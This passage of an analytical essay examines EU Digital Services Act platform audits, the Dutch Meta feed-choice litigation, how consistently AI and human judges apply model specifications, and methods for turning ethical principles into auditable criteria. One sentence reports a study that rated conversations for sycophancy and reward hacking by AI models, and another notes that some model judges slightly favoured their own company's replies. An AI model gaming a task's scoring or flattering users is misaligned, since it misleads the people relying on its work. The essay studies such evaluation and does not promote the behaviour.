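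The auditors also used different methods to check users' control over their feeds. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after someone changed the options, while at Meta it checked that the options were there. KPMG reported that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the period, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

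Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted limits in the evidence, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. If that pattern holds, an auditor who is frank about the evidence makes the client look worse than a less frank auditor would. However, the researchers had only the public reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing.

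One proposal is for auditors to create accounts that imitate real users and record what the platform shows them. This would greatly improve the evidence. For example, an auditor could set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old and look for ads based on profiling. But if the account gave its user's age as 20, behaved like a 13-year-old's and received such ads, the auditor would still need to know whether "reasonable certainty" depends on the stated age to decide whether the platform had broken the rule.

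### A feed choice that did not last

EY found that the option to choose a feed on Facebook and Instagram "was directly and easily accessible from the online interface". A Dutch court later reached the opposite conclusion about the same duty.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the group complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they began a new session or moved between sections of the app. Bits of Freedom (2025) added that the non-profiled feed was hard to find behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages.

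On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. It reasoned that a user who picks a feed without profiling makes a deliberate choice, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't undo it. The court said that making her choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy", and considered this contrary to Article 25 as well. It ordered Meta to preserve the choice after users close the app and to make the option easier to reach on several pages. It pointed to the comments section, where users can tap "For you" or "Latest", as a model.

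EY had checked whether users could reach the option, while the court also required the choice to last. EY may have known about the resets and considered them irrelevant, or it may never have closed and reopened the app. Chapman thinks the Facebook audit was largely desk-based, which makes the second explanation plausible. A written criterion that the choice must persist would have required EY to test whether it did.

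EY's audit covered August 2023 to June 2024, so the apps could have changed before the lawsuit. But when Holznagel reviewed the first audits, he noted that campaign groups had already complained that the apps didn't keep a choice users had made, and that EY had not mentioned the problem.

Meta appealed, but just before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, telling the judges that it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026) therefore dealt mainly with the urgency of the case and the penalties. It upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled by late July. The October judgment is a provisional reading by one country's courts and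 could still be overturned.

The appeal judges also had to interpret "directly and easily accessible". Bits of Freedom argued that the small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app did not make the other feed easy enough to find. The judges disagreed because people commonly recognise the arrow as the symbol for a drop-down menu. A user has to open the menu and then pick a feed, so Pinterest's "one click" may be a stricter definition than the court's.

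Meta also argued that the matter belonged to the European Commission and other EU-level regulators rather than to national courts. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order applies only in the Netherlands, which gives Meta's argument some support. Meta introduced the changes there in January 2026, and Dutch users now have a more lasting choice of feed than other Europeans, although the same EU law covers both. EDRi says in *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) that Meta is still breaking the law in other countries. But Fabbri points out that the Commission has published no official interpretation of Article 27(3). If the Dutch court had waited for one, Meta's own reading would have continued to apply.

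### X changes its auditor

Auditors sometimes avoid having to interpret a duty by reaching no conclusion about it. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

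In the first Facebook audit, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 duties, including Article 25's ban on deceptive design. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this practice and thinks an audit is especially useful when a regulator already suspects a violation.

FTI did not follow the guidance when it audited X in 2024. The Commission was investigating how X met its duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public debate and public health. FTI reached conclusions anyway, and they were unfavourable. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. The table combines Albert's and Chapman's accounts with KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

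| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how features such as recommender systems affect the risks (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion, because FTI could not verify that X had kept them | No negative conclusion |
| Explain recommender systems and offer a choice (Articles 27 and 38) | Planned tests did not go ahead, for lack of resources | No negative conclusion |

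Most of FTI's criticism required little interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to consider the influence of listed features, including recommender systems, advertising and content moderation, and FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of them. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but never produced the assessment.

FTI's criticism of X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread, involved more judgement. X treated the policy purely as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought it could also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects.

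FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), leaves out every duty on which FTI had too little evidence. Holznagel concedes that X may comply less well than other platforms, in which case even a lenient auditor would have found more problems there.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the duties were uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. Albert thinks X replaced FTI with BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinions. Companies can change auditors for good reasons, and some EU audit rules require them to. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, which is too few to show a pattern. Still, an auditor who saw FTI lose X as a client has a reason to be careful about disagreeing with her own clients. She also cannot tell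 whether FTI read the law correctly, because the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency duties but left its investigation of systemic risk open.

The firms disagree about how to combine their conclusions into an overall opinion. According to KPMG, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. EY had the same concern about Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. EY's approach fits the delegated regulation better, because the regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion.

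### What the counts of opinions can show

KPMG counted the conclusions on individual duties in both rounds, leaving out those that auditors withheld.

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of overall opinions that were negative hardly changed, from 84% in 2024 to 83% in 2025, because a single failure makes the whole opinion negative. For recommender systems, the share of negative conclusions fell to zero from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty.

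KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes this as a marked improvement in compliance. Platforms may have improved, but the counts would look the same if they had learned what their auditors look for or chosen definitions that are easier to meet. The second-round reports came out within about two months of the Amsterdam judgment, and none, including those on Facebook and Instagram, had a negative conclusion on Article 27 or 38. Those audits covered an earlier period, and the Dutch ruling did not bind the auditors. But Meta's feeds were resetting users' choices until January 2026, so a platform could avoid a negative conclusion with a design that the court considered illegal.

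KPMG's counting method also affects the counts. Wikipedia had the same auditor in both years, but it went from being the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 to having the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. In 2025 the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article. One failure could therefore count several times, which may explain part of the change.

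Auditors will have more outside guidance for the third round of reports, which covers 2025–2026 and is due around now. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expects them to consider the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, under which it is no longer enough for users to state their own age. The guidelines are not binding, and they interpret a different paragraph from the one on advertising, so Meta could keep its definition of "reasonable certainty". But the delegated regulation names both Commission guidelines and court rulings as grounds for commenting on a benchmark. The next reports on Facebook and Instagram should show whether the auditor comments on Meta's reliance on stated age, and whether a choice of feed now has to last to count as "accessible".

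## How often judges disagree about the same written rule

FTI and BDO audited X in different years, and the New York reviewers who counted one problem and those who counted 17 may not have checked equally thoroughly. Such cases show that verdicts differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the wording of the rules. Measuring that requires several judges to apply the same text to the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "inter-rater reliability" for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence.

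Researchers can measure how often judges disagree about the same written rule by using model specifications, documents in which developers state how their AI models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Many of the rules are as broad as the principles in an ethics audit, but the text is fixed, a chatbot's reply is short enough to judge in full, and researchers can collect thousands of verdicts cheaply by using other AI models as judges. Every judge sees the same rule and reply, so unequal access can't explain their disagreements.

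### Kappa and entropy

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict, but it is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of replies at random, without reading them. On average, they will both pass 90.25% and both fail 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time.

Kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

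κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two judges who each pass 95% of replies would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16. If they each pass half of the replies and agree on 92%, kappa is 0.84.

This version, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement between two judges. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more. It averages the agreement over all pairs of judges and estimates chance agreement from all their verdicts combined.

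Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when judges rarely disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether AI-written legal reasoning contained certain steps. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14 because the steps were nearly always there. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

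Entropy measures how evenly a panel splits on a single reply. If a share p of the judges say that the reply complies, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a panel of five judges is unanimous, the entropy of its verdicts is 0. One dissenter raises it to 0.72 bits, most of the way to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split, and a second raises it to 0.97. An entropy of 0.72 therefore means that one of the five judges disagreed, not that 72% of them did.

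### Three judges and OpenAI's specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three AI models judge whether 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's specification. Each judge received the full specification, the user's request and the reply, and ruled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%.

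Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the replies, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%, an average of about 72%. One judge therefore disagreed with the other two on about two replies in five. Even o3 and Gemini, which flagged almost the same number of replies, disagreed on about 23%. The three judges flagged 40% of replies on average, so they would agree on about 52% by chance (0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52). Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

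Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The OpenAI model wrote a detailed outline without either topic. A duty to be accurate can be read as covering important omissions as well as false statements. Claude flagged the outline because the specification calls for factual accuracy and emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. o3 passed it because it contained nothing false.

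Claude was stricter in some cases and o3 in others. When a user asked for a bank's formula for approving loans, the OpenAI model said it had no access to it and offered a simplified example. Claude passed this response as educational, while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer that the model is not a licensed financial professional. Adjusting for each judge's general strictness would therefore not remove the disagreement.

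The results also depend on how researchers combine the judges' verdicts. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models failed, a possible sign that the specification contradicts itself. Among the requests that divided the models most, all five failed on 9.7% when a majority of judges had to flag each reply, and on 49.4% when one judge's flag was enough.

Zhang and colleagues designed all these requests to be difficult. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In some versions, the user pushed hard for one side. The kappa of 0.42 therefore measures agreement on hard cases, and judges might agree more about everyday ones.

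### Fifty-six rules and everyday conversations

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues took everyday replies from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution as commands. They then had five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether each reply complied with each rule.

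For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the replies. The judges disagreed most often about whether a reply clearly recognised a right to universal equality and fair treatment (94% of replies) and whether it "indicate[d] a desire solely for humanity's benefit" (86%). The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81 bits, which implies that the judges split 3 to 2 on about half of all replies. By contrast, they disagreed on 24% of replies for a rule about opposing torture and slavery, and on 21% for one about respecting freedom of thought.

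Everyday cases may have made some of these rules harder to apply, because most conversations have nothing to do with them. For example, a judge who reads the equality rule literally would fail a good soup recipe because it does not "clearly recognize" a right to equality. A judge who thinks the rule applies only when equality comes up would pass it. The judges had to answer yes or no and could not say that the rule was irrelevant.

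Forced choices can hide a lot of uncertainty. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", each did so in at least 48% of the comparisons. A third option might have removed much of the disagreement over the equality rule, but an auditor who must give a pass or a fail doesn't have one either.

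A judge can also be consistent and still disagree with the others. He et al. had one of the five models apply the rules under 12 different instructions about how to read them. Its verdicts varied least on the equality rule, even though that rule divided the panel most. Likewise, an auditing firm's staff could nearly always agree with one another and still read a principle differently from every other firm.

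### Telling the judges how to read

He and colleagues tested two remedies. The first leaves the rule unchanged and tells all the judges to interpret it in the same way. The researchers adapted 12 strategies for this from canons, the conventions American courts have long used to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, a judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose. Under the "broad" strategy, the judge asks what the rule's author wanted it to achieve. Under "negative implication", the judge treats any list in the rule as complete.

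The researchers tried each strategy on 5,000 replies for the five rules with the highest entropy. The table gives the panel's average entropy in bits.

| The reply must | No strategy | Best of the 12 | Worst of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
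| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best strategy removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy, so much of the disagreement remained. No strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with equality and human control, but least with assumptions about the user. A strategy can also create disagreement about replies the panel had agreed on unanimously. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 strategies added more entropy on those replies, on average, than they removed on the disputed ones.

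Someone also has to choose the strategy, and the choice affects who passes. Switching to a narrow or broad reading reversed many of the models' verdicts. A company whose chatbot gives out soup recipes would want the broad reading of the equality rule. Leaving the strategy open also affects the result, because all five models tended towards broad readings when they had no instructions.

### Rewriting the rule

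The second remedy changes the rule. One model judged each reply under all 12 strategies, and the researchers calculated the entropy of its 12 verdicts. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered it. In one version, they prompted the smaller model with examples of difficult replies and kept its best attempt in each round. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with one reward for agreement among the verdicts and another for staying close to the original text.

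The three pairs below come from the five rewrites that He and colleagues selected. They measured the entropy on 5,000 replies they had not used to find the new wording.

| Original | Entropy | Rewritten | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | Must "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.016 |
| Must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Must "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
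| Must "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | Must "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |

Entropy fell by 72% to 95% across the five rules, far more than under the first remedy. Three of the five rewrites turned a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. Judges agree more easily about a soup recipe, for example, when the rule is a ban on condoning torture, because the recipe obviously passes. But the rule about torture now requires less. If a user asks for help punctuating an essay that defends slavery, and the chatbot corrects the commas without comment, it fails the original rule because it has not opposed slavery, but it could well pass the new one.

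Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the five selected rewrites. By majority vote, the prompting version kept the meaning of only one rule in five. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme", which judges should find easier to agree on but which changes what the rule means.

The test is also limited because all 12 verdicts came from one model following different instructions, not from the panel of five. The researchers chose the rules on which that model's verdicts differed most, and two of these, on torture and freedom of thought, had caused relatively little disagreement on the panel. They did not rewrite the equality rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rewriting a rule would settle a dispute between different judges.

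### Longer definitions and newer models

Berlin and Swanda (2026) provide some evidence on whether detailed definitions reduce disagreement, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work at Cisco, whose AI security platform uses such definitions, so they have an interest in the result. Their definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime include decision rules, exceptions and worked examples, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagreed about a case, an AI model traced the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a correction, which a person accepted or rejected.

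Six models then labelled WildChat conversations. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long definitions, the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The largest drop in disagreement was 57-fold. These raw rates are low partly because most of the conversations were plainly harmless.

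People gained less than models from the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda gave the same definitions to human annotators and compared three of the annotators with three models on 392 conversations designed for safety testing. For non-violent crime, the people failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 30.1% of conversations, and the models on 8.4%. For harassment, the figures were close, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models. Berlin and Swanda think people fall back on intuition because nobody can keep hundreds of lines in mind while labelling. A human auditor with a very detailed standard might rely on intuition too.

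Other recent studies suggest that judges agree more when the question is concrete. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models judged whether replies had complied with harmful requests, with a kappa of 0.90. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared six people with a model judge on whether a reply committed one named violation, and kappa was 0.71. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three models rated conversations for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). They reached 0.63 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. When the same models rated how realistic the test scenarios were, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.15. The studies used different samples and statistics, so small differences between their figures mean little.

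### People as judges

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three crowdworkers whether 60 replies complied with OpenAI's specification. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute these low values mainly to most replies being compliant, so the values alone can't show how often the crowdworkers disagreed. On average, two of the crowdworkers agreed somewhat more with the model judges than with the other crowdworkers.

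The main part of the study tested whether models follow their own company's specifications. When each company's model judged its own replies, Anthropic's passed 82% of them, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly favoured their own replies under their own company's rules, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a little harsher than the other judges under Anthropic's rules. Averaging over judges from all three companies barely changed the results.

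Crowdworkers and AI models are not professional auditors, and studies in which several auditors assess the same AI system seem to be rare. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is perhaps the closest, with six raters who had legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers. An AI model wrote 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems. Three of the six raters scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act.

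Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one generally strict and the other generally lenient. Without them, alpha rose to 0.79. Some disagreements were much sharper. For one credit-scoring system, the three ratings under Article 9, which requires risk management, were 1, 5 and 5.

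All six had attended the same training session on the Act, so auditors from separate firms might agree less. They also read identical extracts, whereas real auditors choose some of their own evidence. But experienced auditors may know the law better than students.

### When judges agree on one reading

The best model in that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. This is weaker evidence that the model could substitute for an expert than it seems, because a median can hide disagreement. If three experts rate an extract 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, so a model that gives a 5 matches it exactly, even though the expert who gave a 1 thought the system almost certainly broke the law.

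*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a minority view can disappear. Three certified examiners for the Thai bar exam and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers under the same official regulation. All 29 graders gave similar marks on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question for which the regulation did not say how to mark a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners considered such answers good and gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10. The third considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 or 2.

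Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the lenient range, and none consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. Across all 15 answers, three leading models had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models agreed mostly because they took the same side on a point the regulation leaves open, so their higher alpha does not by itself show that they are more reliable graders. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that researchers often choose a model judge for its agreement with a human panel, which favours models that share the majority's reading.

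Judges can even agree on a reading that defeats the purpose of the rule. In its specification, OpenAI told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. In one test by Ahmed and colleagues, a user's friend lay unconscious beside a swimming pool. An ambulance was on its way, nobody there knew CPR, and the user asked for instructions. Three chatbots gave them. All three judges ruled all three replies non-compliant, so the entropy of the verdicts was zero. They found the instructions too detailed and the disclaimers too weak. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges applied the rule literally and missed its purpose, since CPR might have saved the friend's life.

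## Turning a principle into criteria an auditor can check

The judges who rejected the CPR instructions all agreed, but they read the rule in a way that defeated its purpose. Audit criteria must preserve the purpose of the principle and still be definite enough for different auditors to reach the same verdict. Philosophers, engineers and accountants have all developed methods for this.

### Narrowing a norm

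Beauchamp describes moral principles as "relatively general norms of conduct", so an obvious way to make a principle usable is to make it more specific. The philosopher Henry Richardson explained how to do this in a 1990 article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, calls the method "highly acclaimed".

Richardson proposed specifying norms, which means adding clauses about what people should do, where, when, why, how, by what means and to whom. For example, doctors can specify "respect patients' autonomy" as "when patients can no longer decide, follow the instructions they wrote while they still could". Richardson was dissatisfied with two more common ways of using principles. Principles are often too general for people to deduce what to do from them, and they conflict. When people weigh principles against one another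 instead, they have trouble explaining why one outweighed the other.

A narrower rule counts as a specification of a principle only if every act that follows the rule also follows the principle. For example, carrying out a patient's written instructions is a way of respecting her autonomy. An insurer that adopts the rule "get users to tap 'I agree'" has replaced the principle with a different one, because getting users to tap without reading the notice follows the rule but doesn't respect their autonomy. The automatic rewriting that turned a duty to oppose torture into a ban on condoning it fails for the same reason, since someone can avoid condoning torture without opposing it.

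But several rules can pass this test. For the insurer's health coach, both "let users reject any goal" and "don't steer users away from what they have decided" pass. Richardson would choose the rule that fits best with the other norms one accepts. An insurer that cares most about getting people to exercise and an auditor who cares most about preventing manipulation accept different norms, so they could both specify the principle correctly and arrive at different rules.

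### From values to measurements

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed a similar method for engineers. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes his "value hierarchy", in which designers translate values into norms and norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, housing for chickens, the value is animal welfare, a norm might be that hens have enough space, and a requirement would be a minimum area per hen. European law requires at least 750 square centimetres per hen in the cages it still permits, and 15 centimetres of perch. An inspector can check both with a tape measure, but someone who knows hens may think 750 square centimetres is far too little.

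In slides published by the Dutch information professionals' association KNVI, Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value, or clarifying what it means in general, from specifying it, or making it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. The distinction helps identify what a dispute is about. If the insurer thinks autonomy means consent and the auditor thinks it means freedom from steering, they disagree about the concept, and more detailed rules about the wording of messages won't help them agree.

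The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) applies the same idea to AI and adds a level for measurement. Its scheme has four levels:

- Values are general ethical concerns, such as transparency.
- Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value.
- Indicators are signs that a system meets a criterion, since one usually can't observe that directly.
- Observables are the possible findings on each indicator, ranked from best to worst.

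Like Mittelstadt, the group holds that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one. It gives the example of a lake whose users all want good water quality, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it judge quality by different criteria. Both use phosphate as an indicator, but the ideal level is lower for drinking than for fish. Even if a laboratory measured the phosphate precisely, the two groups would still disagree about whether the result was good.

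The scheme produces a label like the energy labels on refrigerators. Each value gets a grade from A to G, according to HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart. The AI Ethics Impact Group deliberately leaves it to regulators and users to decide which grades are acceptable.

In its draft for transparency, a company's result depends heavily on how the observables are ranked. One indicator is whether the people a system affects can understand its explanations. The highest-ranked observable is that the company has tested the explanations with those people. The next is that people can complain or ask questions if they don't understand. A lender could therefore earn the middle rank by explaining its decisions with a bar chart that few people understand, as long as it includes an email address for questions. The group says its examples are unfinished and need further negotiation.

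### Respect for autonomy in seven choices

Suppose the insurer and the auditor use this scheme to set a criterion for the health coach. The table shows one way to turn "respect for autonomy" into a number and, for each step, an alternative that a reasonable person could have preferred.

| Level | Choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy means freedom from steering | Autonomy means informed consent |
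| Criterion | The coach does not make users less likely to do what they have told it they want | The coach never plays on guilt, even when this has no effect |
| Criterion | This must hold for users on average | It must hold for every age group |
| Indicator | Share of users who take a day off after telling the coach they want one | Share who say a month later that they resent the messages |
| Indicator | Compare tailored messages with a plain acknowledgement | Compare them with silence |
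| Observable | A drop of less than 5 percentage points passes | A drop of less than 1 point passes |
| Observable | The whole 95% confidence interval must lie below 5 points | Only the measured drop must |

The principle didn't dictate any of these seven choices. The last one looks like a technicality, but it can decide the verdict. Suppose the insurer rewrites its messages and repeats the experiment. Of 1,000 users who get a plain acknowledgement, 650 take the day off. Of 1,000 who get the new tailored messages, 620 do. The measured drop is 3 points, which is below 5. But some of the difference between two groups of this size is luck, and the margin of error is

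1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,000) = 0.042

or 4.2 points. The true drop could therefore plausibly be as high as 7.2 points, and the coach fails. With the same percentages and 5,000 users in each group, the margin would shrink to 1.9 points. The highest plausible drop would be 4.9, and the coach would pass. Requiring the whole interval to lie below 5 makes the insurer prove that its coach is harmless enough. If only the measured drop counted, users would bear more of the risk of an unlucky sample.

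The decision to use an average matters just as much. A 3-point drop overall could mean a 30-point drop among the tenth of users who are over 70 and no drop among anyone else.

The original coach cut the share of users who took their day off from 65% to 36%. That 29-point drop would fail any sensible threshold, so the choices at the bottom of the table matter mainly for products near the limit. The choice at the top matters for every product, because even the original coach passed when judged on recorded consent.

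### What accountants demand of criteria

Accountants have long had to decide which criteria are good enough to audit against. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for the profession. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance work on almost anything except past financial results, and the firms that audited YouTube, Meta and TikTok followed it. Under this standard, criteria must satisfy five demands. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains them roughly as follows:

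- Relevance: the criteria lead to conclusions that help the report's intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they don't omit anything that could affect the conclusions.
- Reliability: similarly qualified auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they lead to conclusions free from bias.
- Understandability: they lead to conclusions that are clear to the intended users.

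A principle that is not clearly specified fails the reliability requirement almost by definition. The IAASB also states that "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria, and auditors should check that the criteria are suitable before they accept an engagement.

One weakness of the standard is that it lets auditors presume that criteria laid down in law are suitable unless there are indications to the contrary. Vagueness ought to count as such an indication, but an auditor who would rather not interpret a word like "frequently" can copy it from the statute into her criteria and cite the presumption. The IAASB also tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria, and prefers the report's intended users to have been involved. Definitions that a platform wrote for its own audit fit that preference poorly.

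*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts this practice to AI. In its "criterion audit", an independent auditor checks a system against published criteria, and the system complies only if it meets all of them. Each criterion must be something the auditor can verify or observe, and must let her form an "unambiguous opinion" on whether the system meets it. In the paper's preferred version, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence, so that she isn't judging her own testing.

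The framework has 14 main criteria for New York's hiring law. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. The law requires only the impact ratios. The framework's developers, who are auditors, added governance and risk assessment because they think nobody can trust the ratios without them. They may be right, but those six criteria come from their own view of what a serious audit needs.

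Some criteria come close to the ideal. One requires the company to have a party accountable for risks of disparate impact, which an auditor can check by asking who that is. Another requires the risk assessment to "demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks". Two competent auditors could easily disagree about what is appropriate or relevant, so this criterion is still too vague. The framework's developers acknowledge that auditors need judgement and training for such cases. They also warn that companies may shop for a lenient auditor, which vague criteria make easier. The developers sell these audits, so they have experience with the problem but also a financial interest in the solution.

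### Explainability against the five demands

The five demands can show what is wrong with a principle and whether a replacement is better. The table applies them to the lender whose model refuses loans. The replacement criterion is based on the auditor's earlier test, in which she planted a mistake in an applicant's file and asked volunteers to find it.

| Demand | "The system is explainable" | "At least 75% of volunteers find the planted mistake using the refusal letter" |
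|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fails, because a pass doesn't tell applicants whether they will get reasons they can use | Meets it for applicants, but is little use to engineers |
| Completeness | Unclear, because nobody has said what it covers | Fails, because it doesn't test whether ordinary letters give the real reason |
| Reliability | Fails, because one auditor may inspect the code and another may question applicants | Meets it if auditors recruit similar people and plant similar mistakes |
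| Neutrality | Fails, because the lender can choose the reading it already satisfies | Depends on who picks the volunteers and the mistakes |
| Understandability | Seems to meet it, but readers will understand different things | Meets it |

The replacement is clearly better but seriously incomplete, because a lender could pass with letters that were easy to understand but usually false. The auditor could also require the model to approve at least 95% of a sample of 500 ordinary refusals when she removes the stated reason from each file and runs the model again. If the stated reason is a missed payment in March, for instance, she deletes that payment. She also has to decide whether to adjust inputs that depend on it, such as the total number of missed payments. I expect most applicants would assume she adjusts them, since a file with no missed payment but a total of one makes no sense.

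A third criterion could require that a named person answer for the decision, which is the other half of what Floridi and Cowls mean by explicability. Each addition makes the criteria more complete, but thirty criteria would produce a report that few applicants could follow. Completeness and understandability therefore compete, and the IAASB leaves their relative importance to the auditor's professional judgement.

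### What the official standards settle

Standards bodies could spare auditors much of this work by publishing criteria that everyone uses. So far they have mostly standardised how organisations should manage AI, and have said less about what a system must achieve.

| Standard | Status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | What a company's management system for AI must include, such as a policy and risk assessments | How fair or explainable a system must be |
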